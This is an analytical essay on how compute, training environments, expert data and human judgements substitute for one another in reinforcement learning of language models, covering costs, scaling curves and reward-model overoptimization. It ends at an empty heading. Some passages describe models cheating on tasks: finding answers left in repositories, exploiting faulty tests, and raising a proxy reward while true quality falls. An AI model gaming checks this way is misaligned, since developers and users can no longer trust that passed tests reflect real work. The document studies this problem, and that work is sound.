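The method is simple, but it extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. This method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including the mistakes in a good attempt and the sensible steps in a bad one. If the reward is only pass or fail, an entire attempt yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a successful attempt at an office task typically took 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

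### When compute buys nothing

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid for the whole group, and the model learns nothing from it. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that succeeds with probability q produces such a group of G attempts with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term is the chance that all attempts succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail. The table gives the results for groups of 16.

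| Success rate | Groups that carry any signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0016 percent | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.6 percent | about 1,000 |
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 108 |
| 10 percent | 81 percent | 20 |
| 50 percent | over 99.99 percent | 16 |
| 90 percent | 81 percent | 20 |
| 99 percent | 15 percent | 108 |

On hard tasks, the number of attempts needed is roughly 1/q. The compute needed to learn from a task is therefore finite if the model could solve it by luck, but it can be impractically large. If q is one in a million, a single useful group takes about a million attempts. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, like the one Mehta and colleagues trained, a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 2N operations per generated token, or about one percent of Chinchilla's training compute.

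That group would contain one success, with an advantage of about 3.9, and 15 failures, with an advantage of about −0.26 each. Training therefore reinforces a lone success strongly, which helps if the answer is right. If a faulty test has passed a wrong answer, training reinforces the error just as strongly, so an unreliable verifier does particular harm on tasks that the model almost never solves.

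Developers have several ways to keep training in the middle of the table. One is to give partial credit. In the example above, no attempt passed all 12 tests, so a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing. Another is to discard tasks that give no signal. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers kept their automatically generated tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 tries. A task with a success rate of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of being discarded under this rule, so the filter saves compute by removing most of the tasks furthest beyond the model's ability.

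A third way is to change the tasks as the model improves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each of which generates unlimited problems at an adjustable difficulty. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running code, and the list gets longer once the model is right at least 90 percent of the time. In a version limited to very short lists, the share of problems that gave any learning signal eventually fell to zero. A version with a very wide range of lengths always had some useful problems, but so few that the model learned slowly.

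None of this helps if the model almost never makes progress on a task. Ritchie and colleagues' starting model rarely completed enough of an office task to pass, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. A leading developer has no stronger model to imitate, so it needs another source of successful attempts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that reinforcement learning still depends on large numbers of demonstrations by human experts.

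### The curve of reward against compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what happens when a developer keeps adding compute to a fixed set of tasks. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 52,000 mathematics problems, which the model went through repeatedly, with 16 attempts at a problem each time. They tracked the share of correct answers on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

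R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

One of their fits to the best recipe gave B ≈ 2. At that value, a run has made 50 percent of its total gain at C_mid, 80 percent at twice that compute and 99 percent at ten times. Another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. Budgets can grow this fast, since Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. DeepSeek-V3.2's budget for this stage exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining cost. On a curve like this one, a single tenfold increase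 would take a run from half of the gain available from a set of tasks to nearly all of it.

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and two newer formulas for the update also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer attempts raised the ceiling too, although both slowed learning at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other changes mainly affected how fast the run approached its ceiling. For example, letting the chips that generate attempts work continuously made progress much faster but left the ceiling almost the same. The method of scaling advantages made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

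The line between choices that raise the ceiling and choices that mainly affect speed is not sharp. Dropping problems that the model already solved 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling in an early test, yet Khatri and colleagues list problem selection among the choices that mainly affect speed. When they took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions of the 8-billion-parameter model reached similar ceilings, even the version without the higher precision. A choice that removes a bottleneck in one recipe may have little effect in another where something else has already removed it.

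For a forecaster, raising the ceiling differs from speeding up the approach to it. Halving C_mid speeds up the approach and is a compute multiplier of 2. Raising the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61 has no multiplier for any pass rate above 0.52, because the old recipe can't reach those rates with any amount of compute. By the first test, the exchange rate is therefore finite only below the old recipe's ceiling.

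It is less certain whether every run has a ceiling like this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute as local approximations to the same learning process. The straight line has no ceiling, so the two give very different long-range forecasts. The fitted curves predicted later training better for some mixtures of training problems and some test topics than for others.

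Khatri and colleagues also define their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. It predicts the gain from more compute for one set of tasks, but not what a new set of tasks would add.

### New environments for the same compute

Zeng and colleagues tested this on a small model that had stopped improving. Its developers had already trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science and other subjects. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on those problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so the larger gain did not come from variety alone. But each hour of compute raised the score over 20 times as much with the new environments as with the old problems, which suggests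 that compute and environments are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the rest of the training set-up the same. They then tested the models on 50 unseen environments. All four did better when trained on more environments. Each environment could generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on just one had plenty of practice but too little variety.

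*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a fixed number of problems. It compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind, writing a function from examples, with training on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. The other three kinds asked the model to predict a program's output, work out which input had produced a given output, or find an input that made a program fail a test. The model trained on the mixed set did better in mathematics, which neither set contained. On coding tests, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. Increasing the number of ordinary coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little benefit.

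Variety does not always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments that present tasks as images and trained models on increasing numbers of them while holding total compute fixed. Performance went up and down as the number of environments increased. They then selected 30 environments that together covered all the skills they had identified, with little overlap or conflict. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on new single-step tasks and its scores on new multi-step tasks.

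| Training environments | Single-step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected for coverage | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Images were a large part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on a mixture. Mixing lowered average performance by 10.7 percent when the tasks were presented as images, but by only 1.3 percent when the same tasks were presented as text. This may explain why Zeng and colleagues, who used text, saw steady gains. The fixed budget also matters, because spreading it over 200 environments leaves little practice in each. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. If environments and compute are complements, a developer who adds environments without adding compute should sometimes see no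 benefit.

*Agent-World* (2026) reports a larger experiment with tasks that require a model to use software tools. The average score in four areas rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments grew from zero to nearly 2,000, with the largest jumps before 500. The paper does not present this as a comparison at fixed compute, so some of the rise may come from extra training. Choosing among environments also becomes more important as their number grows. *EnvSched* (2026) gets better results from the same training budget by favouring environments in which attempts earn different rewards while still covering a wide range of environments, and reports that neither rule was enough alone.

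### Do skills have to be added one domain at a time?

If each new environment taught only its own task, developers would need one for everything a model should be able to do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel comes close to this view. He points to job advertisements from data companies for people who turn old files into polished Word documents or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring rules. Human students don't need this, which he takes as evidence that models are a patchwork of separately trained skills.

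Several experiments count against the strongest form of this claim. Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The trained model ran formal tests in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 38 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. It had apparently learned to check its work and make smaller changes, which is useful in both domains.

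Mehta and colleagues report wider gains after training a stronger model on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on six outside benchmarks, including one that involves building complete systems over many hours, where it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20. They too attribute the gains to a better way of working. On one of the benchmarks, the typical failed attempt before training already passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested change, so the model seems to have had most of the knowledge it needed.

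Both studies come from Surge AI, which benefits if buyers believe that its tasks teach general skills, and each rests on a single training run. In the office experiment, the model had been trained to imitate Kimi K2.6 before reinforcement learning began, so some of its improvement in coding may have come from that imitation. Ritchie and colleagues also did not compare their office tasks with an equal amount of coding training. The model gained 17.5 points on new office tasks, three times its gain in coding. The two tests use different scales, but training on other tasks is probably less efficient than training on the task itself.

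Transfer can also be negative. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. They suggest that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies it picks. Training on mathematics would then favour strategies that work in mathematics, which helps on other tasks that need them and hurts on tasks that need strategies the training has made rarer.

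There is some direct evidence for this in the Qwen model's solutions. Across 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that training created new strategies, because 16 attempts would miss many of the original model's rare ones.

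Giving a model more attempts at each problem gives a better idea of what it could already do. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues usually found that training raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both figures, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent on 1,024. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and can also widen the range of problems it solves within a given number of attempts.

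Researchers do not yet know how to predict which environments will transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examines how much information an environment's states contain, how much planning it demands, and whether models that specialise more in one domain do worse in others. Meanwhile, large developers train on many domains at once. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba's Qwen team needed fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for an early stage of reinforcement learning but covered more than 20 domains in a later one, and expect labs to cover hundreds eventually.

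The two sides are partly talking about different things. Habits such as testing one's work seem to carry over from one domain to another, so a developer needs fewer environments than there are skills. Facts about a particular domain do not appear in an unrelated environment, and a model that lacks them will fail every attempt at a task that requires them and get no training signal. The experiments where training transferred well used models already trained on large amounts of code.

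### Games and checked proofs

Compute can best replace other inputs when tasks are unlimited and results can be checked exactly. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Each game provided new practice, and the rules determined the result. AlphaZero used a different learning method from the group comparison described above, but self-play solves the same problem. The opponent improves at the same rate, so neither side can win almost every game and the results stay informative at every level of skill. Zeng and colleagues had to build adjustable difficulty into each of their environments to get a similar effect.

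Mathematics has an equally strict test. A model can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. By late 2026, AI systems had solved several long-open problems, and proof checkers had confirmed some of the proofs. A checker also helps after training, because a developer can run many attempts at a theorem and keep any that passes. A success rate of one in a thousand may then be enough to prove a theorem, though it would be a poor basis for training.

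Unlike a game, mathematics has no opponent of the right strength. Developers can generate any number of statements to prove, but many will be trivial and others far too hard. They can look for easier steps towards a hard problem. Sancaktar and colleagues tried this in programming, using a model to write easy and medium versions of about 1,000 hard problems. Training on these sequences helped the student model solve more of the medium and hard problems, but made only a small difference on outside tests. A proof checker also can't verify whether a formal statement captures the question a mathematician had in mind, or whether the statement was worth proving.

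Skills learned in a perfect environment may also fail to transfer to other tasks. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) compare AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, with the language model GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to what each had trained on. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. The example is still a good one, because compute completely replaced human examples of Go but gave AlphaGo Zero no knowledge of any other subject.

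Besiroglu and colleagues expected in July 2025 that training with exact verifiers would produce models that could prove theorems and solve hard puzzles, and it has. They did not expect it to be enough for a job such as a lawyer's, where success means building a persuasive argument, putting information in context and eventually winning in court, which no simple scoring program can check.

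## What environments and expert data cost, and who can build them

No simple program can score a lawyer's argument, but a developer can pay lawyers to write realistic cases and grade the results. The same budget buys both chips and expert time, so money looks like a common scale for all the inputs to a model. If data runs short, developers can spend more on it. Tom Davidson expresses this view when he says "The market economy will find a way" in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

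### What developers spend

Developers spend far more on compute than on outside data. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion in the whole first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

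OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in 2026.

| | Outside data | Compute | Data relative to compute |
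|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $1 billion (planned) | about $9.5 billion | about 10 percent |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $500 million (forecast) | about $19 billion | under 3 percent |
| Anthropic | over $1 billion in a year (discussed) | nearly $19 billion in nine months | about 5 percent |

These percentages are rough because the data figures are plans and Anthropic's compute bill presumably includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's two data figures probably cover different purchases. If they covered the same ones, the budget would halve in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the company's plan, also reported by ForkLog, to spend $8 billion on experts and environments by 2030. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, found no good statistics for the whole industry, but investors and insiders guessed that labs were spending over $10 billion a year, most of it from about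 five companies.

Spending on purchased data also excludes the data that developers make themselves. Transformer mentions research showing that most research and development compute goes to producing data and running internal experiments, with only a minority going to final training runs. It also repeats an unattributed guess that generating data takes about 20 percent of compute. For OpenAI in 2026, that would be $3.8 billion, over seven times the forecast for buying data. A forecast that counts only the compute in final training runs misses this spending, even though it pays for compute.

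### How much a task is worth

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculate how much a developer should be willing to pay for one reinforcement-learning task. They run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they benefit if developers accept a high figure.

They start from the cost of the attempts. In August 2025, an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens, and attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so they assume 500,000 tokens a year later. They price these at $15 per million, the rate customers paid for output from the model Grok 4. With 64 attempts in a group, as in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one training run on the task costs

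500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

Developers reuse tasks in several research and production runs. Five uses bring the compute total to $2,400, compared with $480 at the 2025 length. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 of compute on a $100 task that gives a weak signal. They describe data and compute as complementary, and they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees later said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task could cost $20,000.

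The $15 rate is a retail price. If running the model costs the developer a third of that, the compute for a task costs $800. The higher figure is right only if the developer is short of chips and could have sold that computing time to customers.

Complementarity also doesn't imply that the two budgets should be similar in size. If a $300 task gives almost as clear a signal as a $2,000 one, the developer should buy the cheaper task and spend the difference elsewhere. The argument depends on how much more a model learns from a more expensive task, which Erdil and colleagues do not measure. In a discussion published by Mechanize itself, one speaker says that training needs so many environments that labs buy large numbers of cheaper ones. The speaker adds that labs pay more per task for evaluations, where poor tasks would waste researchers' scarce time.

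### What a price leaves out

A developer who allocates money well splits it between chips and tasks so that the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of capability. Prices then give an exchange rate between tasks and computing. A $2,000 task costs as much as 133 million output tokens at Grok 4's price, so the last such task the developer buys should be worth about that much extra computing.

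This rate applies only at today's quantities. What happens if compute grows tenfold while the number of experts stays the same depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a buyer can replace one input with the other. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. Let C and T be the amounts of compute and tasks relative to today, and suppose that tasks take 5 percent of spending. The combined input is

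Y = (0.95 C^ρ + 0.05 T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes C^0.95 × T^0.05. The table holds T at 1 and increases only compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Combined input with 10 times the compute | With 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | about 900 |
| 1 | 8.9 | about 700 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | about 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

All four rows have the same prices and the same 5 percent share today. A forecaster could ignore tasks with little error in the first two rows, but in the last row tasks stop nearly all progress before compute has grown tenfold. The small share of spending in OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures is compatible with any of these rows. To tell which row is right, an economist would have to observe how developers change their mix of compute and tasks as the relative supply of the two changes, and what they gain from doing so.

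Prices also reflect things other than what a model learns from a task. Barber and Denain report that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one for the same task, because the buyer is also paying to keep it from competitors. Data can also be reused, while an hour of chip time can be used only once. SemiAnalysis puts the one-time price of a website copy at about $20,000 and says that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Even 500 copies would cost only $10 million, regardless of how many training runs used them.

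### Text that developers got for free

The price of web text is an even worse guide to its value, because developers paid almost nothing for most of the text used in pretraining. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that, for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text from scratch would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Their estimate is 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3.

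Paying people to write a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion, assuming they write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. This estimate is deliberately low, since it leaves no time for thought or research and ignores the quality of the text. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

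The estimate also assigns the full cost of the text to each model, although many models can train on the same text, and it assumes the same wage however many writers are needed. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are about a trillion words, which would take roughly 290,000 people a year to type full-time. Hiring that many writers would probably push up their pay, and finding that many good ones would be harder still.

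Kandpal and Raffel's main argument is that authors deserve compensation, but they also suggest that researchers study "price-optimal" models, which give the best performance for a budget that has to cover both text and training. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law gives a first answer. When text costs money, the condition for the best balance becomes

αA/N^α = s × βB/D^β

where s is the share of the total bill that goes to compute. With free text, s is 1, and this is the condition for a compute-optimal model. As text becomes more expensive, s falls, which favours a larger model and less text.

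Suppose the text for the compute-optimal model with 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens costs 300 times as much as its training, the ratio for GPT-4. If each token is used once, the cheapest way to reach the same loss is a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters trained on 540 billion tokens. It uses ten times the compute and less than a fifth of the text, and it cuts the total bill by nearly four fifths. If the price of text then doubled, the developer would cut the amount of text by only another 7 percent, because the model is already close to the largest reduction the formula allows, which is 8.5-fold. The larger model is far outside the range of the original experiments, but the example shows that a developer who responded strongly to one price rise can have little room to respond to the next.

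### How people build an environment

Environment builders often start by copying a piece of software. To train a model to use an office messaging program, for example, engineers write an imitation of it and fill it with plausible users, messages and files. Task writers then add instructions and a grader for each task. They must then check whether the task is possible and suitably hard. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention having another person solve the task without seeing the answer. They also run models on it, and several want the models to succeed at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

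Builders also have to look for ways a model could cheat. In a coding task, for example, a model may find the answer in a later version of the project left in the repository. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important measure of quality.

A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, compared with about $20,000 for a simpler website. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If each copy supports 300, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task and the simpler one adds about $67. Coding environments more often contain a single task, because real projects already exist and are cheap to set up. Most of the cost is then for writing and checking the task.

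Companies that own a product know its details and unusual cases better than outsiders who copy it. Some work with AI developers, as the biology software company Benchling does with Anthropic. Others refuse, such as Amazon, which has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. Developers can still pay someone to imitate such a site, but the owner might not sell them its records of how people use it.

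### Which experts are scarce

Money has drawn many people into this work. The data company Mercor says its network includes over five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier, according to a financial document cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About two thirds of its revenue goes to the contractors.

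One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality. Another interviewee worried that contractors might hand the work to a language model. In China, Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The suppliers annotated the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest.

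硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers run experiments to see whether a supplier's data improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is bad. These tests take compute, so developers need compute to identify good data as well as money to buy it. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4 percent.

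The most advanced tasks are also limited by the number of people who can write them. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers. He told Transformer that training models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, requires tasks written by red-teamers, who specialise in attacking systems to find their weaknesses. There are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire," he said. He also warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

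McIntyre has an interest in making his product seem scarce, but his account and the founder's can both be true. Many people can write a realistic spreadsheet task, but few can devise an attack that defeats a current model. Higher pay can bring those few into the industry quickly, but training more takes years.

Better models also raise the standard a task has to meet. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes an expert who could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of the contractors at the data company Labelbox earn over $90 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week costs $3,600, so the labour cost of each task the model fails would rise from about $1,000 to $2,400. This is one person's experience in one subject, but it shows how the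 exchange rate between expert time and compute can change because models improve.

Some companies are responding by hiring experts permanently. Z Finance reports that Handshake AI employs about 800 full-time. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended this in 2025, arguing that a task meant to teach months of work needs a specialist's continuous attention for months. This may produce better tasks, but it uses more expert time for each one.

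### Models that build tasks for other models

If models could build environments without human help, the price of an environment would fall to the price of the compute used to build it. Models already do some of the work. TrustList reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, though the salary figure probably excludes payments to contractors.

Automated systems for building environments have so far relied on different amounts of human material. DeepSeek's coding environments used problems and working fixes that programmers had already supplied, while Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments needed no stock of existing problems. Erdil and colleagues argue that program-generated tasks are narrow and give weak training signals. The large gains from those 400 environments are evidence against this as a general claim, but short reasoning problems are very different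 from running a mock online shop, one of the tasks Erdil and colleagues expect developers to want.

Tasks written by specialists can bring large gains, though the model-written questions in Guo and colleagues' experiment were less successful. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a test in which Mercor trained a Qwen model on 1,928 specialist-written tasks. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells this kind of data, and its test doesn't show how much the same number of model-written tasks would have raised the score.

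Checking tasks is harder to automate than writing them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 very hard tasks. In 50 of them, the tests are faulty and pass a wrong answer in 10 percent of attempts. The other 950 are sound, and the model solves each in 0.1 percent of attempts. The developer keeps every task with at least one success in 100 attempts, the rule used for DeepSeek-V3.2. This keeps nearly all of the faulty tasks but only about 90 of the sound ones, so the share of faulty tasks rises from 5 percent to 36 percent.

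If the model solved the sound tasks 10 percent of the time, the share would stay at 5 percent. The filter therefore works for tasks within the model's ability and fails for those just beyond it, where a developer most needs new tasks. Repeating the process doesn't fix this. A model trained on the surviving tasks learns to exploit some of their faults, and if that model also writes and filters the next batch, the rule doesn't remove those faults.

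Mathematics has independent checks, such as proof checkers, but most office work has no equivalent. Transformer reports sceptics' objection that models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to create realistic data about them, and won't until they have trained on such data. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that builders had produced many useless copies of websites by letting a model write the code and leaving the bugs in.

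The objection is weaker if people stay involved. An expert can describe the job and judge the finished task while models write the software, fill it with data and look for loopholes. If models cut the expert's hours on each task by 90 percent, the same experts can produce ten times as many tasks, and a 99 percent cut allows a hundred times as many. But as long as part of every task still needs an expert, the supply of tasks can't exceed a fixed multiple of the experts' time, no matter how much compute the developer adds.

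## Human judgement as a training signal

The part of a task that still needs an expert is often judging the finished work, such as deciding which of two answers would be better for a patient. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score as many attempts as the developer can generate. Whether compute can replace human judges in this way depends on how long the scores stay accurate once a model is being trained to raise them.

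### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose raters pick A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time. Each gap in score is then about 1, so A's score is about 2 higher than C's. The formula predicts that raters would pick A over C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

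A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The correction is proportional to the probability the reward model had given to the rejected answer being chosen, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

The developer then uses these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

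### Past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Because human labels would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure true quality.

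The small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, true quality relative to the start followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it.

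The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the formula gives the same pattern whatever the constants are.

| Distance from the start, relative to the peak | Gain in true quality, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 percent |
| 1 | 100 percent |
| 2 | 61 percent |
| 2.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −30 percent |

In these runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore leave the model no better than when it started, and a longer one would leave it worse. Added compute lowers quality past the peak, though a developer can avoid the loss by stopping in time. No amount of further training against the same reward model raises quality above the peak, so quality above that level has no positive compute equivalent.

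Compute can still help when it is spent on the reward model. Larger reward models trained on the same comparisons had higher peaks, and β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters instead left the peak at almost the same distance.

Additional compute did not substitute for more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised true quality. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on the same comparisons four times over did not change true quality after optimisation, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

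Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through a training run, using the model's latest outputs. If the constants stayed the same in every round, splitting a run into k rounds would add βd log k to the final quality. Gao and colleagues derived this term but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

### How much the comparisons allow

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the problem as picking the best from a large set of answers whose quality varies at random, and prove that the gain can be at most about

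σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of compared answers relevant to a given prompt. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1. The gain therefore depends on the number of answers sampled or the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller, up to a constant factor. Once there are fewer relevant comparisons than sampled answers, extra compute adds nothing, which corresponds to an elasticity of zero in the previous section's table.

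Both inputs also have steeply diminishing returns. If the number of relevant comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of that number, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

To test how the formula handles comparisons, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best quality each could achieve by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. With exact labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. When noise reversed a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95 percent. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the team has not yet repeated the test with human raters or with a language model trained against the scores.

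The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) choose them during training instead. Their method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers the raters compare next. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons chosen this way gave the same quality as 200,000 collected in advance. By extrapolation, they expect a million to match a billion, but the measured saving is tenfold. The raters were again simulated, this time by a reward model trained on real human choices.

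This method uses compute to reduce human labour, since it generates and scores extra answers so that people have fewer questions to answer. It also makes training wait for their replies. Collecting 20,000 choices at 64 per batch takes over 300 batches. The total wait would be about five hours if 64 raters were on call and each choice took a minute, or about ten months if each batch took a day to come back.

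### When the decline happens

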